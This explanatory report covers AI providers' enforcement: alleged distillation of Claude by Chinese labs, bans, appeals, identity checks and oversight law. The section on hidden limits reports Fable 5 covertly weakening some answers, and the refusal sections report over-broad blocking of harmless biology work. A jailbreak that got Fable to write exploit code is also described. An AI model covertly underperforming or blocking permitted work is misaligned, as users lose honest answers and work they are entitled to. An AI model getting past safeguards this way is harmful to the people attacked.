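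A larger accusation followed in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models, had generated 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports the letter. In September Anthropic raised the total to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.

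The two counts overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If the letter included everything up to 5 June, at least 122 million exchanges came in the following eight weeks, and the daily rate more than tripled after Anthropic wrote to the senators. That would mean its defences were failing. Alternatively, Anthropic may have found earlier traffic that it had missed, which would mean it took months to see the size of the campaign.

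The campaign was using more than 3,500 accounts when traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, though press reports often pair that number with the campaign's 151 million exchanges. At the peak, each account averaged around 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. The campaign used more accounts in total, as one group alone had nearly 5,000. When Anthropic banned that group, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one.

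Anthropic's September figures cover periods of different lengths, so the daily averages in the last column make for a fairer comparison.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
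| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Much of this traffic was meant to extract Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before its final answer and which is especially useful for training. Anthropic responded by using classifiers to detect these attempts and by showing customers only a summary of the reasoning.

Anthropic's September report also names SenseTime and, again, MiniMax. It says SenseTime bought recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors, and alleges that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company to collect conversations. Anthropic points out that the reseller offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none of MiniMax's own. This lends some support to the allegation, though a reseller might also choose its products based on what customers want.

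Besides collecting answers, DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude, an American model, while the customers thought they were using a Chinese one. One customer was an IT operator working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry, and the operator's requests exposed passwords for a government database. These users had not chosen Anthropic, yet its investigators learned enough about them to describe their work in a public report. Fraud investigations can therefore intrude on the privacy of people who took no part in the fraud.

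### How strong the attribution is

The case against each company rests mainly on records that only Anthropic holds. Some of the links Anthropic describes are specific. In February it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers through request metadata, and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. If Anthropic has described these matches accurately, they are hard to explain by coincidence.

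Other evidence is weaker. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. A lab trying to copy the best model would switch, but so would a reseller whose customers wanted the latest version. Anthropic also found that this traffic fitted MiniMax's public product plans, which is stronger evidence than the switch.

Shared reseller networks add to the uncertainty in the counts. Some of the accounts that Anthropic associates with Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the number of exchanges credited to each company depends on how well Anthropic separated the companies' traffic.

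On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations. In an advisory, they named six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and said the copying had gone on since at least late 2024, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. This adds some weight, but the agencies may have used part of the same evidence, because Anthropic gives its findings to the authorities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also agreed to share information about distillation, as Music Business Worldwide notes. Matching findings from the three companies would be more persuasive if each had identified the accounts before seeing the others' conclusions.

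The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment on the US advisory. DeepSeek and Z.ai did not immediately reply to the Associated Press, whose story Broadband Breakfast ran as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

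China's commerce ministry responded that the accusations were baseless and that distillation is a neutral technique companies everywhere use. It also accused Washington of a double standard, saying US developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate method too. But Anthropic also complains about fake identities, stolen cards and access from a country where it doesn't sell, and the ministry doesn't address those in its argument. Anyone can download an open Chinese model and train on its answers without pretending to be someone else.

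*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who sees an attempt to "kick away the ladder" in the AI race. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused less than three months after the article appeared.

Chinese labs probably used Claude's answers on a large scale without permission. The exact totals, and who in each company approved the work, are less certain. An independent examiner with access to the account records could settle much of this without Anthropic having to publish anything that would help the labs avoid detection.

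### From a group of accounts to a published finding

Some investigations are much easier for outsiders to check because the accounts lead to material on the open internet. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists six steps in the company's work: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen safeguards and share findings. A case OpenAI published on 25 August 2026 followed most of these steps.

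OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with posts on social media. A group of ChatGPT users wrote their prompts in Russian but asked for comments mostly in English, and told the chatbot to remove any signs that the writer was Russian. They reached ChatGPT through VPNs (virtual private networks), which hide a user's location. OpenAI bars access from Russia, so the language of the prompts, the hidden locations and the requests to disguise the writer's origins together gave investigators good reason to continue.

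They then searched other sites for the comments and found them on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Many promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel and claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. One user also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at audiences in countries such as Germany, the United States and France, and repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian.

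OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the institute's website, so the investigators had to examine them by other means. They checked 36 articles linked to named experts and found that 34 had been published elsewhere first. An article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Another referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans named that coalition after traffic lights, and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", so the text was probably a machine translation.

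OpenAI banned the accounts and concluded that they very likely originated in Russia. It also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia. It put the campaign at the lower end of the third level on a six-level scale of how far influence campaigns spread. Most posts had few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

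Outsiders could test these findings. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, found that the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute (Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*). The Jerusalem Post reported that the institute describes its library as having "full source attribution", but OpenAI's examples contradict this. The institute's website was still online after the bans, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI can close ChatGPT accounts, but it cannot take down a website that someone else hosts.

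In its published report, OpenAI refers to a "cluster" of accounts without giving a number, and does not say when it first noticed them or how long they had been active. Readers can judge whether the campaign was real, but not how quickly OpenAI found it.

A second report, in October, depended more on what the suspects had written about themselves. Russian users had asked ChatGPT to draft internal reports on their work, which included running a fake research centre in Latin America with local staff who apparently did not know its origins. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had "helped get them caught" (KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026)).

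Such reports are useful but unreliable, because the people who wrote them wanted to impress their superiors. Some had asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for, even when they had played no part in them. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI could not corroborate all the claims, and did not give the number of accounts or identify who was ultimately behind them.

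### Fake listeners on Deezer

The Burke Institute's website used the names of real experts, while fraud on a music service can involve fake listeners. Streaming companies generally divide royalties according to how often people play each track, so a fraudster can profit by uploading songs and having software play them. AI makes producing the songs almost free.

Deezer, a French streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Listening to one minute of each track would take nearly 190 people working eight-hour shifts, so Deezer has to use software to detect them. It labels these tracks for listeners and keeps them out of its recommendations.

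Few people seem to want AI-generated music. It accounts for only 1% to 3% of all streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of its streams were fraudulent. If the 85% figure still applied, genuine listening could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

Deezer has to detect AI-generated tracks from their sound and fake plays from the accounts behind them, and the two call for different responses. A human musician can buy fake plays, and some people sincerely enjoy AI-generated songs. Deezer labels every AI-generated track it detects and excludes it from recommendations, even if its listeners are genuine, and this would also harm a human artist whose work the software misjudged. A single play is no more suspicious than a single question to Claude, so detecting fake plays requires the same kind of evidence as detecting fake chatbot accounts.

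### Identity checks

AI labs increasingly want to know who their users are. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would ask some Claude users to prove their identity. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that checks may appear during routine platform integrity reviews or as part of other safety and compliance measures. In September, Anthropic gave more specific triggers, including signs that someone is reselling access or using Claude from China, Russia or Iran. Accounts that fail the check lose access.

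NDTV quotes Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 8 July, as saying the company may collect an image of a government identity document and the details on it, a photo or video of the user, and "facial geometry templates", which are measurements of the face that let software compare it with the document. A company called Persona Identities runs the checks and holds the documents and face data. Anthropic can look at the records when it needs them, for example to decide an appeal. It says it uses the data only to confirm identity and not to train its models.

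Checking the identity of suspicious account holders shuts out fewer honest people than banning them outright. Suppose that 2% of a million accounts are fraudulent, and that software flags 90% of those along with 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 18,000 fraudulent accounts and 9,800 honest ones, so about 65% of the flags would be correct. Flags for threats of violence are correct far less often, because such threats are much rarer than fraud. But an automatic ban would shut out all 9,800 honest people. If the provider asks for identification instead, and one in ten of those honest people refuses or can't complete the check, 980 of them lose their accounts.

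The other 8,820 keep their accounts but have to submit a document and a photo of their face, even though they did nothing wrong. The privacy policy says users "choose" to do this, but those who refuse lose access. Vineet Kumar, founder of the CyberPeace Foundation, told NDTV that collecting these records creates "a significant concentration of sensitive information". He questioned whether the checks are necessary and proportionate, how safely the companies store the data and what users can do if something goes wrong.

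Using Persona keeps the documents off Anthropic's systems, but it makes Persona a target for thieves. If face data is stolen, people can't change their faces the way they can change a leaked password. Identity checks also reduce privacy for people who tell a chatbot things they would not tell a doctor, because the provider then has good evidence of who said them.

Anthropic's investigations also show the limits of identity checks. A person with genuine documents can pass a check and then let others use the account. A check would not have stopped the hackers with the stolen API key either, because the company that owned the account had not lied about its identity. Identity checks raise the cost of running thousands of fake accounts, so they help a great deal against resellers but much less against a few determined people.

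Biology offers the strongest argument for limiting access to verified users. Research on a new drug and on a new poison can involve the same questions, so a classifier can't distinguish them by the text alone. Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is to restrict them to trusted users it has verified as legitimate. In one 30-day check of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A ban based on affiliation would therefore mostly stop harmless work, and providers that limit access to trusted users will have to decide which of those scientists should get it.

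The objection to identity checks is weakest when a provider has specific evidence of resale or when the abilities are this dangerous. It is much stronger for routine reviews, because someone who has given no cause for suspicion gets little in return for a face scan. Deleting the documents soon after a successful check and keeping only the result would reduce the harm from a leak but leave less evidence for later disputes.

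### Revenue from customers who break the rules

Providers earn money from many of the accounts they are supposed to close. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The company took in $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, so that would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Such estimates depend on how much of the rule-breaking the company detects.

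Mint's article suggests that the figure probably includes AI labs that trained on Claude's answers, but these labs may account for only a small part of it. The campaigns in the table above add up to about 190 million exchanges. Even at a dollar per exchange, which is generous, they would have earned Anthropic $190 million, less than an eighth of the low estimate. Anthropic's counts leave out some periods, so the true total could be higher. Still, most of the money may well have come from other violations, such as ordinary people in barred countries using Claude through resellers.

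Anthropic has a conflict of interest in enforcing its rules, because a heavy user who breaks them is also a valuable customer. In the first half of 2026, 83% of its revenue came from usage-based payments rather than regular subscriptions, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). The pressure to keep such customers was particularly strong in the autumn, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and its monthly revenue growth had fallen from 88% in February to 4% in September, by the analyst Henry Blodget's calculation. Stricter enforcement could have contributed to the slowdown, but so could competition and the seasonal effects that Anthropic mentions in its filing.

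Providers also have incentives to catch fraudulent accounts. Fraudsters with stolen cards may bring in no lasting revenue, since the real cardholders can dispute the charges. A lab that copies Claude can undercut Anthropic later. Public accusations of copying against Chinese labs also support Anthropic's political aims, because it favours tighter export controls on chips and has asked Congress to penalise the labs responsible. Anthropic's position on copying is awkward, since music publishers are suing it for allegedly training Claude on song lyrics without a licence. Anthropic argues that such training is fair use.

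These incentives probably make Anthropic more willing to pursue rivals than a reseller whose customers pay on time and pose no threat. To its credit, the company disclosed the 5% to 7% estimate, although a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such things.

The conflict could also affect when a provider bans accounts. Investigators may have a good reason to watch a campaign before closing it, because they can learn who is behind it, but the provider may be earning fees in the meantime. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and followed it through to the launch of the new model. Anthropic's post gives no date for the bans, so outsiders can't tell how much of the watching was necessary.

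## How access is restricted and how appeals are handled

Closing an account, as Anthropic does with resellers, is one of the harshest restrictions a provider can impose on a customer. Most are milder, and many affect people who have broken no rule. The table lists restrictions on individual users and customers first, roughly from mild to severe, then two that limit access to a whole model. Most rows describe Anthropic's practice.

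| Restriction | Who decides | How fast | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused answer | The model or a classifier | During the reply | That the service won't help, sometimes with a reason |
| Answer from a weaker model | A classifier | During the reply | That a switch happened and which model answered |
| Ended chat | The model | During the conversation | That the chat is closed |
| Warning | Software or staff | After one or more flags | That the company suspects a violation |
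| Limits for minors | The provider, for a whole age group | At sign-up or after an age check | The general rules for that group |
| Hold on an organisation | The provider | Without advance notice | A message at login |
| Ban | Software, with staff confirming it according to Anthropic's notices | Sometimes right after an identity check | Often only that "signals" broke the rules |
| Access for vetted organisations only | The provider, partly in consultation with the government | Before release | What the programme is for |
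| Government order | A government department | Within hours | Whatever the company makes public |

### Refusals and weaker models

A chatbot may refuse a request because it was trained to, or because a classifier blocks the reply. Anthropic added an alternative with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, when classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

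When a conversation switches models, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, but may still have to guess the cause. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a passage on a web page can trigger the switch. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit it or send it to a weaker model themselves.

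Anthropic also charges some users for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any output. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and Anthropic says these classifiers have its lowest false positive rates. A biologist on usage-based billing whose harmless question is blocked still pays for that request, and again for the weaker answer.

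Some flagged requests get no answer, not even a substitute one. On Opus 5 and 5.5, these include attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

Many of Fable's false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of requests that are probably harmless but that the company blocks anyway to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

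By September Anthropic had narrowed these restrictions. It expected Fable 5.1 to intervene 85% less often in medical and biology questions, and about 60% less often in some users' cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If the company's view of what is dangerous had not changed, roughly 85% of the earlier biology interventions had affected questions it was willing to let Fable answer three months later. Anthropic defended its original choice by saying that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

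### Hidden limits on Fable 5

Fable applied one of its restrictions without telling users. In a 319-page safety document published with the model, Anthropic disclosed that Fable would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage".

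Anthropic apologised the next day and said flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, it explained that it had chosen a hidden safeguard because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, which makes a visible one take longer to get right. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests by mistake.

That is an advantage, but a user who doesn't know about a restriction can't appeal it or take the question elsewhere. The company also loses the complaints that would reveal its mistakes. A researcher could publish a comparison of AI models without knowing that Anthropic had weakened some of the answers.

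### Ended chats, warnings and age limits

In August 2025 Anthropic gave its most capable Claude models the ability to end a conversation as a last resort, when a user persisted in abuse or in extremely harmful requests. The user could start a new chat immediately, so the penalty was small. In autumn 2026 Anthropic changed its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude, to forbid cruelty towards the model. Users who repeatedly abused Claude could then lose their account as well as the chat.

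Warnings give people a chance to stop breaking the rules. For businesses that use the API, Anthropic bases warnings on the level of violations across the whole account, so violations by a few employees can lead to a warning for the whole business. Anyone who thinks a warning is mistaken can email Anthropic.

Age limits apply to everyone in an age group, whatever they have done, as with the teen version of ChatGPT. Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to check a user's age with an identity document. An adult whom a provider mistakes for a minor may have to submit such a document to regain full access.

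### Models for vetted organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release. It offered the model only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The programme began with around 50 organisations, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, according to NDTV. By June it had about 200, including the US government (NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026)).

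Mythos 5, which followed in June, is the same model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Vetted and public access therefore differ mostly in which classifiers run, and Anthropic can remove these one subject at a time. It planned a version for selected biology researchers without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. It has since opened verification programmes that security professionals and life-science organisations can apply to.

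Vetting users makes sense for hacking, as it does for biology, because the wording of a request rarely shows who is asking. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalled early testers telling him that people should need a gun licence to use Mythos. But Anthropic decides who gets access, in consultation with the US government. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the model as much as Google does. Applicants that Anthropic turns down depend on Anthropic to reconsider.

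### The US government's order of June 2026

A government can also restrict access to a model. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

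Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. The order was the first known case of the United States using export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Businesses that had built Fable into their own software also faced interruptions.

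The government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

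Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders could check it because the models were publicly available. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and industry leaders asked the government to lift the order, arguing that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at such work.

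Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the company's efforts had "yielded significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day, after about two and a half weeks.

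Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for research. According to DW, Lutnick linked the lifting of the restrictions to such commitments, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more of ordinary users' harmless requests during routine coding.

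Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, provided they use a transparent process set out in law. Officials may have to act in an emergency before the evidence is complete, but they should still give their reasons to the company that has to fix the problem. An order based on nationality was also a poor fit for the service, because Anthropic didn't know its users' nationalities. Users had nobody to appeal to, because Anthropic had not made the decision and the order was not addressed to users.

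### Customers who lost their accounts

On 18 April 2026 more than 60 people at Belo, a Latin American payments company, lost access to Claude at once. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X that he had no idea which policy the company had violated and that the only way to appeal was a Google Form. More than 15 hours later he wrote that Anthropic had restored the accounts and apologised, and that "apparently it was a false positive", according to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*.

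NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the suspension notice. In it, Anthropic said that its automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" and that staff had reviewed these "to validate our system's findings". If so, a person looked at Belo's case and still got it wrong. The reviewer may have misjudged the company's activity, or may only have confirmed that the signals existed. Molina couldn't tell which, and he couldn't rebut the accusation because Anthropic hadn't named an offence.

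CafeF's *Anthropic khóa toàn bộ 110 tài khoản của cả công ty* reports a US farm-technology company's account of a worse case the same month. All 110 employees received suspension emails one Monday morning, and each assumed the ban was personal until they talked on Slack. After 36 hours they had no reply to their appeal. The company's API account kept running up charges and a renewal invoice arrived, but the administrators couldn't log in to check either. Staff wondered whether questions about fertiliser or GPS satellites had triggered a classifier.

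The founder objected that one employee's conduct could shut out a whole company. Anthropic has some reason to act against groups of accounts, because resellers also run many accounts together. But it could suspend the suspected accounts and contact the administrators before cutting off everyone else, at least when a business has a genuine payment record.

In October, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported that users complained of losing their accounts immediately after uploading Russian passports for an identity check. One was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available, and had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Another user appealed without success. A user in Georgia received almost the same notice as Belo. Anthropic did not comment.

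Anthropic's policy on supported regions is based on where people are, and the earlier version did not mention citizenship. An updated version, in force since 12 November, also considers who owns a company (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*). A passport is weak evidence of where someone lives. Meduza found that the bans affected Russians abroad who had no residence permit elsewhere, so Anthropic may be treating them as residents of Russia unless they prove otherwise. If so, asking for a visa or a lease would be fairer than banning them immediately. It is unclear how common these cases are, because the reports come from users' own posts and some people with Chinese passports passed the check.

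Anthropic lists three main grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. Banned users can appeal by logging in to claude.ai and filling out a form, and the Safeguards team can investigate. Banned users can usually still export their data. If Anthropic has put an organisation on hold, a member whose own account is in good standing can ask for a review. Anthropic sets no deadline for replies and warns that they are taking longer than normal.

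### What the appeal figures show

Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and more than ten times as many for the first half of 2026. The table adds two calculated columns: the share of bans that were appealed, and the share of appeals that reversed the decision (the overturn rate).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share appealed | Overturn rate |
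|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 11% |

The periods are not fully comparable because Anthropic (2025) described only violations of the Usage Policy as grounds for action, whereas Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. That change can't explain the eightfold jump in 2026, which came later. The copying campaigns and the reseller network that Anthropic had described by June can't explain the jump either, because the number of accounts they involved together was well under 1% of the number banned. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason.

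Between the last two periods, appeals rose about as fast as bans, but overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The identity checks it introduced for flagged accounts can't be the cause, because the policy allowing them took effect only on 8 July.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

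The overturn rate does not establish the error rate, which is the share of all bans that were wrong. Critics have read the low overturn rate as evidence of mass injustice. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese article, calls appeals almost pointless and argues that most people who take the trouble to appeal must be genuine heavy users. But resellers also have money at stake and may appeal for that reason. A defender of Anthropic would make the opposite mistake by concluding that 89% of the bans were right because 89% of appeals failed.

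Three things stand between the two rates. Most banned users never appeal. Many of the accounts are probably fake, so the total is a poor basis for judging how real people fare. And Anthropic judges the appeals against its own decisions, so a reviewer who trusts the same misleading signals will repeat the original mistake. Ignoring guilty users who talk their way back in, the relationship is

overturned bans = bans × e × a × c

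where e is the error rate, a is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and c is the share of those whom the reviewers recognise as innocent.

Only the number of bans and the number overturned are public, which is not enough to determine the error rate. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, the 42,000 overturned bans would be the only mistakes, about 0.4% of all bans. If only one in five appealed and half of those won, there would be 420,000 wrongful bans, or 3.7%.

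Re-reviewing a random sample of bans would give a much better answer. Experienced staff would decide each case again, including bans that nobody appealed, much as moderation teams check their own decisions. A sample of 3,000 cases, the size used in the moderation example, would take six people about a week.

Fake accounts would have to be sampled separately. If 90% of bans hit fake sign-ups and none of those were mistakes, an overall error rate of 1% would mean that one in ten of the real people banned were banned by mistake. Accounts with a payment history, which Belo presumably had, should have their own sample and published error rate.

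Even a second reviewer may lack the facts that would clear someone. An account's records may not show whether a Russian user in New Zealand has settled there or is visiting, so staff would have to ask some users in the sample for evidence. Having an outsider re-decide some rejected appeals would also help.

### What European users can demand

In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store material that users give them. If such a service closes an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give clear and specific reasons, including the facts and rule it relied on and whether it used automated tools. A notice about "a high volume of signals" would probably not be enough.

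Online platforms, which also make users' material available to the public, have further duties unless they are small businesses. Under Article 20 they must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they may not decide those complaints by software alone. Under Article 21 a user can take the dispute to an independent certified body at little or no cost. That body's decision does not bind the platform, so a user who wins may still have to go to court.

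These rules fit social networks better than chatbots. A chatbot company may act as a platform when it lets people publish chats, share custom assistants or post in a forum. But a private conversation isn't public, so a user banned over one probably has no right to an internal complaint or an outside dispute body. The right to be given reasons might still apply if storing a user's chat history makes the provider a host, but that is open to argument. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine doesn't resolve these questions, because the three articles are written for hosts and platforms.

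Anthropic says that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall under the EU's Digital Services Act, but its overview doesn't list them. An EU user who loses an account over a private chat may therefore have weaker rights than one who has a single public post removed. The EU's standard reporting forms include a section on complaints, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, but providers fill them in only for the parts of their service that the Act covers.

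OpenAI discloses less than Anthropic about how often it bans people worldwide. On its moderation page, OpenAI lists the measures it can take, from warnings and limits on sharing to closing an account, and says it considers the law, the severity of the violation and any past violations. It says only that it "may notify" users of its reasons. Users can appeal by email or through the support desk, and OpenAI "may reassess" the decision, though it promises to reverse the decision if the appeal succeeds. It warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to further action.

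OpenAI's guidance for Europeans, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, covers reporting content, moderation decisions and appeals. OpenAI's moderation page doesn't give the number of bans, appeals or reversals, so readers can't calculate an overturn rate.

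## How people check AI decisions before they take effect

When an insurer, employer or hospital uses AI to judge an insurance claim, a job application or a medical scan, someone who works for that organisation, called the deployer, should often check the result before it affects anybody. By contrast, a banned Claude user can appeal only after losing the account.

### Approving every case, approving exceptions and supervising

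*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual distinction between three arrangements. A person "in the loop" approves every decision. A person "on the loop" lets the system act, monitors it and intervenes in exceptional cases. A person "over the loop" sets the objectives and reviews overall results, usually with the power to change the system or stop it.

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a day and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking every decision would take 833 hours a day, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. If the software sent staff only the 5% of claims that looked unusual, about five people could do the work. One supervisor could read 100 random claims a day and watch for a rising refusal rate.

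Checking every claim costs more than reviewing only exceptions or supervising the system, but it protects patients much better. If the software misreads an ordinary-looking bill and refuses to pay it, only an insurer that checks every claim can catch the mistake before it takes effect. A supervisor may notice that refusals have doubled and stop the system, but by then many patients will have received refusal letters. When staff review only exceptions, they see only the cases the system flags as difficult, so a mistake it makes with high confidence takes effect without review.

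### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border work.

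According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. They must also generally tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. An employer could appoint well-trained staff, give each 2,000 applications a day and argue that it had complied, though a regulator might answer that "support" includes enough time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on providers, since the design of the work and its context also cause the bias. For example, a software company can warn recruiters about automation bias but can't reduce their workload.

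These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that installs a hiring tool in 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never have to meet Article 14. A private health insurer's claims software may fall outside the rules entirely, because the list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for health insurance but not claims handling.

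The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies and covers many more decisions. As the National Law Review explains, Article 22 prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with exceptions such as consent. If a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand that a human intervene.

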